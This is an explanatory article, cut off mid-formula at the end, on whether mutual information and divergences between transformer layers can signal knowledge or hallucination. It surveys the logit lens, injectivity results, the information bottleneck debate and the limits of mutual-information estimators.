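# Mutual information between layers as a sign of knowledge and hallucination in transformers

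## What does it mean to measure information between a transformer's layers?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It turns a prompt into an answer by passing the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for every piece of the text. Its answers are sometimes fluent but wrong, a failure called hallucination. Many methods for detecting hallucinations use the output, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its words or whether it gives the same answer twice. Other researchers analyze the vectors with information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. They hope that information moves through the layers differently in a model with reliable knowledge of a subject than in a model without it, and that they can measure the difference before anyone has checked the answer.

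"Information between layers" can refer to at least five different quantities. They need different data, and a good result for one is not evidence for another.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. The largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model still popular for this kind of study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model replaces each token of the prompt with a vector of 1,600 numbers, called an embedding, and sends these vectors through 48 layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, or representation. A prompt of 100 tokens produces 4,800 hidden states in this model.

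Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the hidden state for "it" can take in something about the noun that "it" stands for. A small feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add their output to it, which makes the hidden state a running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have contributed so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step from layer l to the next as

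hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where h is the hidden state and F is the layer's contribution. (For a single token, F also depends on the hidden states of the tokens before it, through attention.)

After the last layer, the output projection converts the final hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model picks the next token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so a ten-token answer takes ten passes through the layers.

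### The logit lens

A middle layer's hidden state has the same length as the final one, and often much the same format, because the layers only add to a shared sum. An experimenter can therefore apply the output projection early and see which next token scores highest. This method, called the logit lens, shows what the model would predict if the later layers' contributions, F in the notation of Belrose and colleagues, were set to zero. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model must name the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle" stays about the same across the layers, while that of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises towards the final layers.

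Belrose and colleagues give reasons for caution about treating such a sequence of readings as a record of how the model reaches its prediction. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model similar in design to GPT-3, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. On two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer (a matrix and an offset) that brings the early reading as close as possible to the model's final output. Because the correction is trained to match that output rather than the truth, it cannot introduce the right answer.

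Even with a well-behaved lens, a token that ranks first at layer 10 may drop in rank later, and information that later layers depend on may never appear as a top-ranked token (*PatchLens*, 2026). Any measure built on the lens has the same limits.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random quantity, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

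I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It is the same in both directions, never negative, and zero exactly when the two quantities are independent.

For a small example, suppose someone runs a large number of prompts through a model and records a single fact per layer: whether a certain coordinate of the last token's hidden state is negative or positive. Let X be the sign at layer 10 and Y the sign at layer 20, with these made-up proportions:

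| | Y negative | Y positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X negative | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| X positive | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If we don't know X, the sign at layer 20 is equally likely to be positive or negative, so H(Y) is 1 bit. If we know X, Y matches it 80% of the time, and the entropy of an 80/20 split is 0.72 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.28 bits.

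Pointwise mutual information makes the same comparison for one pair of outcomes and equals log₂(p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))). For a prompt with two negative signs, this is log₂(0.40/0.25), or 0.68 bits. For a prompt where the signs differ, it is log₂(0.10/0.25), or −1.32 bits, which is negative because the combination is rarer than it would be by chance. The average of these values, weighted by how often they occur (0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32), is the mutual information of 0.28 bits.

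Calculating mutual information requires the whole table, so it can't be done for a single prompt, which falls in only one cell. Even the pointwise value for that cell depends on proportions that have to come from many other prompts. Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, give this as a reason not to judge individual answers by mutual information, and use a divergence instead.

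The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

If P is a 90/10 split and Q is 50/50, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q is 0.53 bits, and from Q to P it is 0.74. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by measuring P and Q each against their average and taking the mean, which never exceeds one bit. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the table above to the table we would see if the two variables were independent, with 0.25 in every cell.

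Belrose and colleagues tested whether the logit lens is biased toward some tokens by averaging its predictions over a large body of text and measuring their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's final output. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. It was 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of quite different sizes.

### Hallucination, and how researchers score a detector

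A factuality hallucination is false about the world, such as a wrong birth year. A faithfulness hallucination is not supported by the text that the user supplied, such as a claim in a summary that the original does not contain. An answer can be faithful but false if it correctly repeats a wrong date from a passage. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) tests for faithfulness hallucinations using reading-comprehension questions with a passage, and for factuality hallucinations using trivia or search-engine questions without one. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (Kim, Lamb and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on one kind of faithfulness hallucination, in which the model answers a question even though the passage does not contain the answer.

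A detector assigns each answer a suspicion score, and the usual measure of its quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random sound one. Suppose three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two sound answers score 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

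AUROC measures only how well the scores rank examples. It can't be used to choose the threshold for a warning, or to determine whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of error. It also depends on what the experimenters counted as a hallucination, so an AUROC of 0.75 can mean different things in different papers. Kim and colleagues compute it for separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones, regardless of the model's reply. Chatterjee and colleagues compute it for separating wrong answers from right ones, and judge correctness by similarity to a reference answer.

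### What "the model knows" can mean

Experimenters have two practical ways to decide whether a model knows something. The first is to check that it answers correctly and keeps doing so when they reword the question or sample the answer again. Repeating the test matters because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time. The second is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the model's hidden states. If the probe can recover the correct answer, the hidden states contain that information in some sense, even if the model writes something else.

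A model can fail the behavioural test for knowing an answer but pass the probe test. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts in which KEY1 stands for "apple" and, after a long stretch of filler, KEY2 stands for "banana". More filler follows, and then a request for KEY1. With 256-token stretches of filler, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, often named the wrong word. On those failed trials, a probe on the last layer still recovered the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

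### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that information passes through the layers to the answer when a model has the knowledge a question calls for, and that this flow is weak or disordered when the model lacks that knowledge. Kim and colleagues state this most directly, proposing that hallucination arises when a model lacks the information it needs to pass messages effectively through its internal processing. They report that hallucination shows up as "usable information deficiencies in inter-layer transmissions". Chatterjee and colleagues describe a decoupling, in which the internal representation of the output depends less on that of the input when an answer is hallucinated than when it is sound, where the dependence is strong.

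"Flow" is a metaphor here. Every layer runs on every prompt and produces one hidden state of the same size per token, whether the question is about Napoleon or a king who never existed. Only the contents of these vectors can differ, so the hypothesis can't be tested until someone picks a quantity to compute from them.

The hypothesis also leaves open which way some quantities should move. Disagreement between layers, for example, may accompany factual recall as well as error. In LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, Chuang and colleagues noticed that the predictions kept changing in the last few layers precisely when the next token was a name or a date, and they interpreted the late change as factual knowledge entering the prediction. Badash and colleagues avoid having to choose a direction by training a classifier on examples to learn which patterns of disagreement go with errors.

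### Five quantities under one name

Measuring information between layers literally means estimating the mutual information between the hidden states of two layers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, do this for successive layers of models with up to about 3 billion parameters, using more than 300,000 short sequences for each estimate. Their score is the mutual information for the last token of a sequence, whose hidden state reflects everything before it, minus the average for the same tokens fed in one at a time. *Exploring Information Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares each layer with the embeddings in an emotion-recognition task, and finds that the mutual information gradually declines between layers 12 and 28. Such estimates don't require answers to be marked right or wrong, but they describe a model's behaviour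 on a body of text rather than on any single question.

Chatterjee and colleagues measure dependence between the prompt and the answer within a single layer, rather than between layers. They take up to 20 keywords from the prompt and the same number from the answer, collect their hidden states at a middle layer, and compute the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence, between the two sets. The samples are the tokens of a single exchange, so the method gives a score for each answer. It needs no training on labelled answers, but someone must still choose the threshold below which a score counts as suspicious.

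Kim and colleagues measure usable information, which is the information that a specified, limited family of predictors can extract. They run a question through the model with and without its passage, use the logit lens to see how well each layer predicts the question's tokens, and add up the gains from including the passage. The calculation does not use the answer's tokens, so the score reflects how well the passage and question fit together. Linking that score to hallucination requires separate evidence.

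Researchers measure divergence between layers in two ways that are easy to confuse. Chuang and colleagues apply the logit lens to an earlier layer and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the resulting next-token distribution and the final layer's. They use the result to choose better tokens during generation, not to flag bad answers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same method. Badash and colleagues apply softmax to the hidden states themselves, without converting them to distributions over the vocabulary. They treat each state's coordinates as outcomes with probabilities and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence for every ordered pair of layers. A 32-layer model gives a grid of 1,024 numbers, from which their classifier predicts whether the answer is correct. These "probabilities" have no obvious meaning.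 Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with the weights that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Such a rotation would change the grid, which counts against reading its entries as amounts of information, though the grid can still be a useful input to a classifier.

Finally, Karim and colleagues define available information as the mutual information between a hidden state and the correct answer. They compare it with used information, which is the mutual information between the model's choice and the correct answer. To measure either one, the experimenter must know the correct answers beforehand.

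| Quantity | What is compared | Over what samples | Are labels needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between layers | Hidden states at two layers | Many prompts | No |
| Prompt–answer dependence | Hidden states of prompt tokens and answer tokens, in one layer | Keywords of one prompt and its answer | Not for the score |
| Layer-wise usable information | Predictions of the question's tokens with and without the context, at every layer | Tokens of one question, or an average over many questions | Not for the score |
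| Divergence between layers | Distributions derived from two layers | One token at a time | Not for the divergence; yes for a classifier trained on it |
| Information about the answer | A hidden state and the correct answer | Many prompts with known answers | Yes |

Yadkori and colleagues (2024) use mutual information among several sampled answers, which is a measure on the model's output and not on its layers.

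The differences in the table affect how a result should be interpreted. In the example with the two signs, if the sign at layer 20 were always the opposite of the sign at layer 10, the layers would never agree. Yet their mutual information would be at its maximum of one bit, because either sign could be worked out from the other. If both layers instead gave the same fixed reading for every prompt, the divergence between them would be zero, and so would the mutual information. A finding that layers diverge more when a model hallucinates therefore doesn't, by itself, show whether they share less information.

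## Is the mutual information between two layers a meaningful number?

Of the five quantities, mutual information between the hidden states of two layers best fits the phrase "information between layers", but in its exact form it is the least useful. A trained transformer computes the same hidden states every time it receives the same prompt, so the exact value usually depends only on the set of prompts.

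### Ten bits for any model

Take 1,024 different prompts, all equally likely. Suppose the model gives each prompt its own distinct vector at layer 10, and again at layer 20. Before we look at anything, the vector at layer 20 could be any of 1,024, so its entropy is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. The vector at layer 10 tells us which prompt went in, and therefore which vector must come out at layer 20. No uncertainty remains:

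I(L₁₀;L₂₀) = H(L₂₀) − H(L₂₀|L₁₀) = 10 − 0 = 10 bits

Nothing in this calculation refers to what the model has learned. A model with random weights also gives 10 bits, as long as its vectors are distinct, and so do 1,024 questions about kings who never existed. With 2,048 prompts the answer is 11 bits. If someone calculated the value separately for 1,024 sound answers and 256 hallucinated ones, they would get 10 bits and 8 bits, and the gap would reflect only the sizes of the two groups. (The earlier example with signs gave 0.28 bits because it kept one sign per layer and threw away the rest of the vector.)

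The mutual information between two layers is typically infinite when the inputs are continuous. Suppose the input is a real number between 0 and 1 and a layer doubles it. Each binary digit of the output reveals another digit of the input, and there are infinitely many digits. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) gives a general result for networks that add no noise and have strictly increasing activation functions. The mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite if the input is continuous, and equals the entropy of the input if it is discrete, for all but a negligible set of weights. Text is discrete, so language models fall under the discrete case. But many estimators treat hidden states as draws from a smooth distribution, which makes the value infinite again.

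### Different prompts, different hidden states

The 10-bit example assumed that no two prompts share a vector. This can hold even though several parts of a transformer are many-to-one. The normalization step in GPT-2, for instance, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, so two vectors that differ by the same constant in every coordinate come out identical. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that such components prevent a model from being invertible on arbitrary vectors, but that it can still be invertible on the restricted set of inputs it receives.

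Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that it almost always is. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. Their theorem concerns the final hidden state of the last token, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Pick two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume.
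2. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. If they first differ at the fifth token, for example, an attention head can copy that token's identity into the last position.
3. Random initialization therefore has zero probability of landing on weights where the two prompts collide. The number of possible prompts up to a fixed length is finite, so the same holds for all pairs together.
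4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weight space, but it can't flatten a region with volume into one without. Training therefore doesn't create collisions either.

The proof assumes real-number arithmetic and smooth activation functions, but actual models round their numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code through several models and compared every pair of last-token states, about 5 billion pairs. No pair was closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 after the last. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the most similar states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs for Gemma3-1B. They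 also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions in one layer. On GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long.

The mutual information between layers is constant only if each layer gives different prompts different activations. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) shows that, for each layer, either some pair of prompts collides (produces the same activations) for every choice of weights, or nearly every choice keeps all prompts distinct. In tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with hidden activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers.

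So the 10-bit example is a fair description of real models. It also applies to their output, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to next-token probabilities. The complete distribution almost surely identifies the prompt, even when the most likely token begins a false answer.

This is a problem for the hypothesis that information flows weakly through a hallucinating model. If "information" means mutual information with the prompt, the last token's state contains all of it whether or not the model is hallucinating. Nikolaou and colleagues likewise conclude that when a probe fails to recover something about the input, the reason is not that the information is missing. But injectivity guarantees only that different prompts produce different states. Two states that are 0.001 apart count as perfectly distinguishable, even if no later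 layer responds to a difference that small. The hypothesis therefore has to be about information that the rest of the model can use.

### What the data processing inequality implies

The data processing inequality is the theorem that processing a signal cannot add mutual information about its source. If B depends on X only through A, then

I(X;B) ≤ I(X;A)

In a transformer, let X be the prompt, A the hidden states of all tokens at layer 5, and B the hidden states of all tokens at layer 6. Layer 6 computes B from A alone, so the theorem applies, and information about the prompt can't increase from one layer to the next. The injectivity result implies that it doesn't decrease either, so the exact value is the same at every layer. *Exploring Information Processing in Large Language Models* reported a gradual decline between layers 12 and 28. That decline is therefore more likely to reflect how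 the paper's estimate responds to the changing arrangement of the vectors than an actual loss of information.

The theorem gives no such ordering for a single token. For example, a set of prompts might contain 1,024 questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", where X is always one token. The embedding of the question mark is the same in every prompt, so it contains no information about X. The first layer's attention can bring in the hidden state of X, and the question mark's state may then contain all 10 bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the information was already at another position.

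The same goes for later layers. The question mark's state at layer 5 isn't enough to compute its state at layer 6, since attention also needs the layer-5 states of the earlier tokens. But if the model is injective, so that the state at layer 5 identifies the prompt, someone with the model's weights could in principle work out the prompt, run the model and obtain the state at layer 6. The first state therefore determines the second in the sense that matters for mutual information, even though the layer doesn't compute the second from the first alone. This is why the exact mutual information between two last-token states is normally the full entropy of the prompts.

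The model's weights are part of the fixed function, so facts stored in them add no mutual information. The question about Washington State has one correct answer, so the prompt already determines "Olympia" for anyone who knows geography. Over many such questions, the hidden states of a model with random weights have as much mutual information with the correct answers as those of a model that gets every question right. Mutual information measures what an ideal observer could decode from the hidden states, which is much more than a probe can decode.

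A network can create usable information without violating the data processing inequality, because the inequality applies to mutual information and not to what a limited observer can extract. Kim and colleagues incorrectly describe this as a violation. Decrypting a message, for example, makes it readable but adds no information beyond what was already in the ciphertext and the key.

### The information bottleneck dispute

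These objections come from an argument about why neural networks generalize, or do well on examples they haven't seen. According to the information bottleneck theory, a good hidden layer keeps the information needed to predict the label and discards everything else about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked how much information each layer carried about the input and the label during training. Their network was tiny by current standards, with layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and it had 4,096 equally likely inputs. To get finite values, they divided each neuron's output range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin the output fell into. Information about the input first rose and then slowly fell. They called this decline compression and linked it to good generalization.

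Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result and then replaced the network's tanh activation function with ReLU. Tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, while ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers, and those networks still generalized well.

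They traced the difference to the bins by studying a single neuron. While its weight is small, tanh outputs cluster around zero and occupy few bins. As training increases the weight, the outputs spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When the weight becomes very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1 and falls in one of the two outermost bins, so the measured information falls to about one bit. The outputs within each bin still differ, but by less than the width of a bin. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading as the weight grows.

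Two further checks supported this explanation. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly over the neuron's input instead of its output, most layers of the same tanh network showed no compression. When they used the computer's full numerical precision, the mutual information for most layers stayed at 12 bits (log₂ 4,096) throughout training. It fell only in the smallest, highest layers near the end of training, where some tanh outputs were so close to their limits that they were no longer distinct at that precision.

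Because mutual information is constant in such a network, Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the rise and fall could not have been a change in mutual information. They argued that the binned number had tracked clustering instead. During training, the hidden states of inputs from the same class move closer together and begin to share bins. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that prevented tight clusters, compression almost vanished, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. The difference is small and the problem is a toy one, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that compression causes generalization.

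*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the bins and noise to the size of each layer's activations and found compression in some ReLU networks, depending on their random starting weights. Geiger's *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) reviewed 20 such studies, of which five observed no compression and nine had mixed results. Geiger argued that studies with different estimators don't really contradict each other, because their graphs plot different quantities under the same axis labels.

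All of this work studied small classifiers and the mutual information between a layer and the input. The same problem applies to two layers of a transformer, because it requires only that the network be deterministic and map different inputs to different activations.

### Making the number finite and informative

A useful measure must discard some information, so that not every pair of distinct vectors counts as perfectly distinguishable. An analyst can do this by adding noise, using coarse bins, or limiting the observer's ability to tell vectors apart.

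Geiger illustrates how bin size affects the result with 512 inputs whose hidden states form four equal, well-separated clusters. If the bins are so fine that every point gets its own, the result is log₂ 512, or 9 bits, which reflects only the size of the dataset. If each bin holds one whole cluster, the result is 2 bits, and if one bin holds every point, it is zero. The 2-bit result is informative, but it describes how the points are arranged at a scale the analyst chose.

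For large layers, even very coarse bins may be too fine. Keeping only the sign of each coordinate in a 1,600-number hidden state leaves 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible bins, so most prompts will probably still be alone in their bin. Goldfeld and colleagues had this problem with a network for recognizing handwritten digits. Using two bins per neuron on 10,000 images, they estimated mutual information at almost exactly the maximum of log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, at every layer and every stage of training.

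Added noise works in much the same way. The analyst replaces the hidden state h with h + Z, where Z is random, and two prompts become hard to tell apart when their states are close compared with the size of Z. The mutual information is then roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable clusters, so it depends on the scale of the vectors. Saxe and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear network in which one weight shrinks and the next grows to compensate. Suppose the input is a normal variable with variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.1. With a first weight of 1, the noisy hidden state has 1.73 bits of information about the input. Dividing that weight by ten and multiplying the next by ten leaves the output for each input unchanged, but reduces the information to 0.07 bits.

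Transformers have a similar problem with depth. von Strauss found that distances between hidden states tend to grow from layer to layer because the vectors get longer, and that they are roughly stable after rescaling. If we added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each coordinate at every layer in the Llama-3.1-8B example above, the closest prompts would be hard to tell apart after the first layer, but all 100,000 would be distinguishable after the last, where the smallest distance is 0.620. The measured information would therefore appear to increase with depth, which the data processing inequality forbids for the network's full set of states. The inequality doesn't apply here because the noise is added only in the analysis and never passes from one layer to the next.

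Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks that add random noise to every hidden layer as they run, so that mutual information is finite and the inequality holds again. In their digit recognizer, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 left the number of errors on 10,000 images at about 50, while 0.5 raised it to 2,200. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) instead calculates exact mutual information in networks built to compute with very few distinct values. Both approaches describe modified networks, not existing language models. Rounding an existing model's activations wouldn't necessarily help either, since so few prompts collided at 4 bits in von Strauss's tests. Language models do have one source of randomness, since they usually sample each token of the answer, but once a token has been chosen, the hidden states for the text so far are fixed.

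Limiting the observer avoids the need for bins or added noise. Usable information, which is measured this way, can be low even when the mutual information is at its maximum. Kim and colleagues note, for instance, that encrypting a text lowers its usable information. This approach fits the hypothesis about hallucination most closely, because that hypothesis concerns what later layers can do with a hidden state. But the result depends on the observer as well as the state. A linear classifier, a larger network and the model's own output projection can give three different values for the same vectors, and a low value may mean only that the observer was a poor match.

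### From a population to a single answer

Even if one of these methods gives a sensible number, that number is an average over many prompts, whereas a hallucination detector has to score a single answer.

Pointwise mutual information gives each prompt its own score, but with exact hidden states that score only measures how rare the prompt is. If a prompt has probability p, its vector at layer 10, its vector at layer 20 and the pair of vectors all have probability p too. The pointwise mutual information is therefore log₂(p / (p × p)), or log₂(1/p). A prompt that makes up one in 16 of the population gets 4 bits, and one that makes up one in 1,024 gets 10 bits. The score doesn't depend on the layers or on whether the answer is true.

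Pointwise values are more useful when the observer is limited. For a target y and an input x, pointwise usable information is log₂ p(y|x) − log₂ p(y), where both probabilities come from a predictor. If the predictor gives a token a probability of 1/4 with the passage and 1/16 without it, the passage contributed 2 bits. Kim and colleagues take these probabilities from the language model itself, so they don't need to collect a new population for each question. The model's training data serves as the population, and a badly calibrated model will give misleading values.

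Chatterjee and colleagues instead use the tokens of a single exchange as the population. But these tokens are not independent draws, because attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the states of later ones. A high score could result from repeated wording or a shared topic as well as from a sound answer.

Badash and colleagues train a classifier on divergences between layers instead of mutual information, but the classifier still depends on a population, because its training set consists of answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

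## How is mutual information estimated from hidden states, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Adding noise or choosing bins makes mutual information finite, but an analyst still has to estimate it from a limited number of prompts. The available methods work best when the variables have few coordinates or share only a few bits. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and two layers of the same model may share many bits.

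An artificial case with a known answer makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose the hidden states at two layers have 4,096 coordinates each, as in Llama-3.1-8B. Every coordinate follows a normal distribution and has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart at the other layer, and the 4,096 pairs are independent of one another. For one such pair with correlation r, the mutual information is

I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

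which is 0.2075 bits when r is 0.5. Information from independent pairs adds up, so the two layers share 4,096 × 0.2075, or about 850 bits. Real hidden states don't follow such a simple distribution, and no formula gives the corresponding number for them.

### Binning

Binning, the method that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used, counts how many samples fall into each combination of bins:

I ≈ Σ p(i,j) log₂ [p(i,j) / (p(i) p(j))]

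Here p(i,j) is the fraction of samples with X in bin i and Y in bin j. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, point out two sources of error. Binning loses detail in the distribution, and the fractions in a finite sample differ from the true probabilities. The estimate converges to the right value if the number of samples goes to infinity first and the bins then shrink.

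With hidden states, there are too few samples to fill the bins, and almost every sample has a bin to itself. For 1,024 prompts, the histogram formula then gives 10 bits, even if we randomly re-pair the states so that the two layers are unrelated. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with 10,000 samples per task, reports that the histogram method was no longer viable once X and Y had four coordinates in total.

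### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov and colleagues replaced fixed bins with neighbourhoods that are small where samples are dense and large where they are sparse. Their method, known as KSG after its three inventors, works as follows:

1. For each sample (x, y), find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two samples is either their distance in X or their distance in Y, whichever is larger.
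2. Count how many samples are closer than this in X alone, and call the number nₓ. Do the same in Y to get n_y.
3. Average over all N samples:

I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the average, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

If X and Y are strongly dependent, samples that are close in X are usually also close in Y, so the counts are small and the estimate is high. With 1,000 samples and k = 1, a sample with counts of 5 and 3 contributes 4.9 bits to the average, while one with counts of 23 and 23 contributes almost nothing.

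The derivation assumes that the probability density is constant within each neighbourhood. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) shows that this assumption fails when Y is nearly a function of X, because the samples lie along a thin ridge and most of the box around each one is empty. Two layers of a transformer are an extreme case of such dependence. The paper also proves that the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the true mutual information. The formula also has a maximum value. With k = 1, 1,024 samples can never give more than 10.8 bits, regardless of the number of coordinates, because the counts can't fall below zero.

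Irrelevant coordinates are another problem, because they contribute to the distances but contain no shared information. Czyż and colleagues tested KSG on normal variables in which only two pairs of coordinates were correlated. With five coordinates per variable, the estimate was about 70% of the true value, and with 25 it was 10%.

### Neural lower bounds

Neural estimators don't try to work out the density at all. They train a network to tell matched pairs, such as the hidden states of one prompt at two layers, from random pairs, in which the states come from different prompts. *MINE*, short for mutual information neural estimation, does this with the Donsker–Varadhan formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence (*MINE*, 2018):

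D(P‖Q) = max over T of { E_P[T] − log E_Q[eᵀ] }

P is the distribution of matched pairs and Q is the distribution of random pairs, so the divergence between them is the mutual information. The critic, T, is a function that gives each pair a score. Any critic yields an estimate at or below the true mutual information, so training searches for the critic that yields the highest estimate.

In the example with the signs at layers 10 and 20, the signs match in 80% of matched pairs and 50% of random pairs, and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Suppose a critic gives a score of 0.5 when the signs match and −0.5 when they differ. To get bits, we use powers of 2 instead of e. The first term is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.30. The average of 2ᵀ over random pairs is 1.06, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.085, so the bound is about 0.215 bits. Using the pointwise mutual information as the score (0.68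 for a match and −1.32 otherwise) gives a bound equal to the mutual information, 0.28 bits.

This guarantee holds for true averages, but in practice we only have sample averages. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) explains why the second term causes trouble. An average of exponentials can depend mostly on extremely rare pairs with very high scores, and a sample of ordinary size will contain none of them. In the worst case, a critic has memorized its data and gives every matched pair a score of F and every random pair a score of 0. The estimate is then F, which can be any number, even one far above the true value.

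Mutual information estimates can have high variance even with a perfect critic. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that the variance of NWJ, an estimator closely related to MINE, is at least (eᴵ − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information in nats and n is the number of random pairs. MINE's variance grows exponentially in the same way when n is large. With 1,000 random pairs and a true value of 10 bits, the standard deviation of NWJ is at least 1.5 bits. At 20 bits it is at least 47 bits, which makes the estimate useless.

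InfoNCE, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), is much steadier. It turns estimation into a matching task: given x, find its partner among K candidates. The critic f gives each candidate a positive score, and the estimate is the average of

log₂ [ f(x, y) / mean of f(x, y′) over all K candidates y′ ]

where y is the true partner. Because y is one of the K candidates, the mean is at least f(x, y)/K. The ratio therefore can't exceed K, and the estimate can't exceed log₂ K. With 1,024 samples to compare, InfoNCE gives at most 10 of the 850 bits in our example. It would have the same ceiling if the layers shared 20 bits or 8,000.

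*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) describes the estimate as having high bias and low variance, meaning that when the true value is large, repeated runs give similar values that are much too low. The estimate is also inaccurate just below the ceiling. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) derives a tighter limit that applies even with a perfect critic. If the true value is 2 bits, four candidates give at most 1.19 bits and 64 candidates at most 1.93. The paper reduces this bias by adding cases in which none of the candidates is the partner, which lets the critic learn the absolute size of the required ratio.

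If each prompt has a distinct hidden state at both layers, an ideal critic can match every pair of exact states. InfoNCE then reaches its ceiling of log₂ K, where K is the number of candidates, for both a trained model and a random one. A lower estimate means that the critic used couldn't match all the states. That may be interesting, but it depends on the critic's architecture and training as well as on the model under study.

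### A limit on guarantees

One might hope that a better estimator will remove these ceilings. McAllester and Stratos proved that no method can, if it has to come with a guarantee. Suppose a method turns N samples into a number that is below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then for any distribution and at least 50 samples, there is a 96% chance or higher that this number is no more than

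2 ln N + 5 nats

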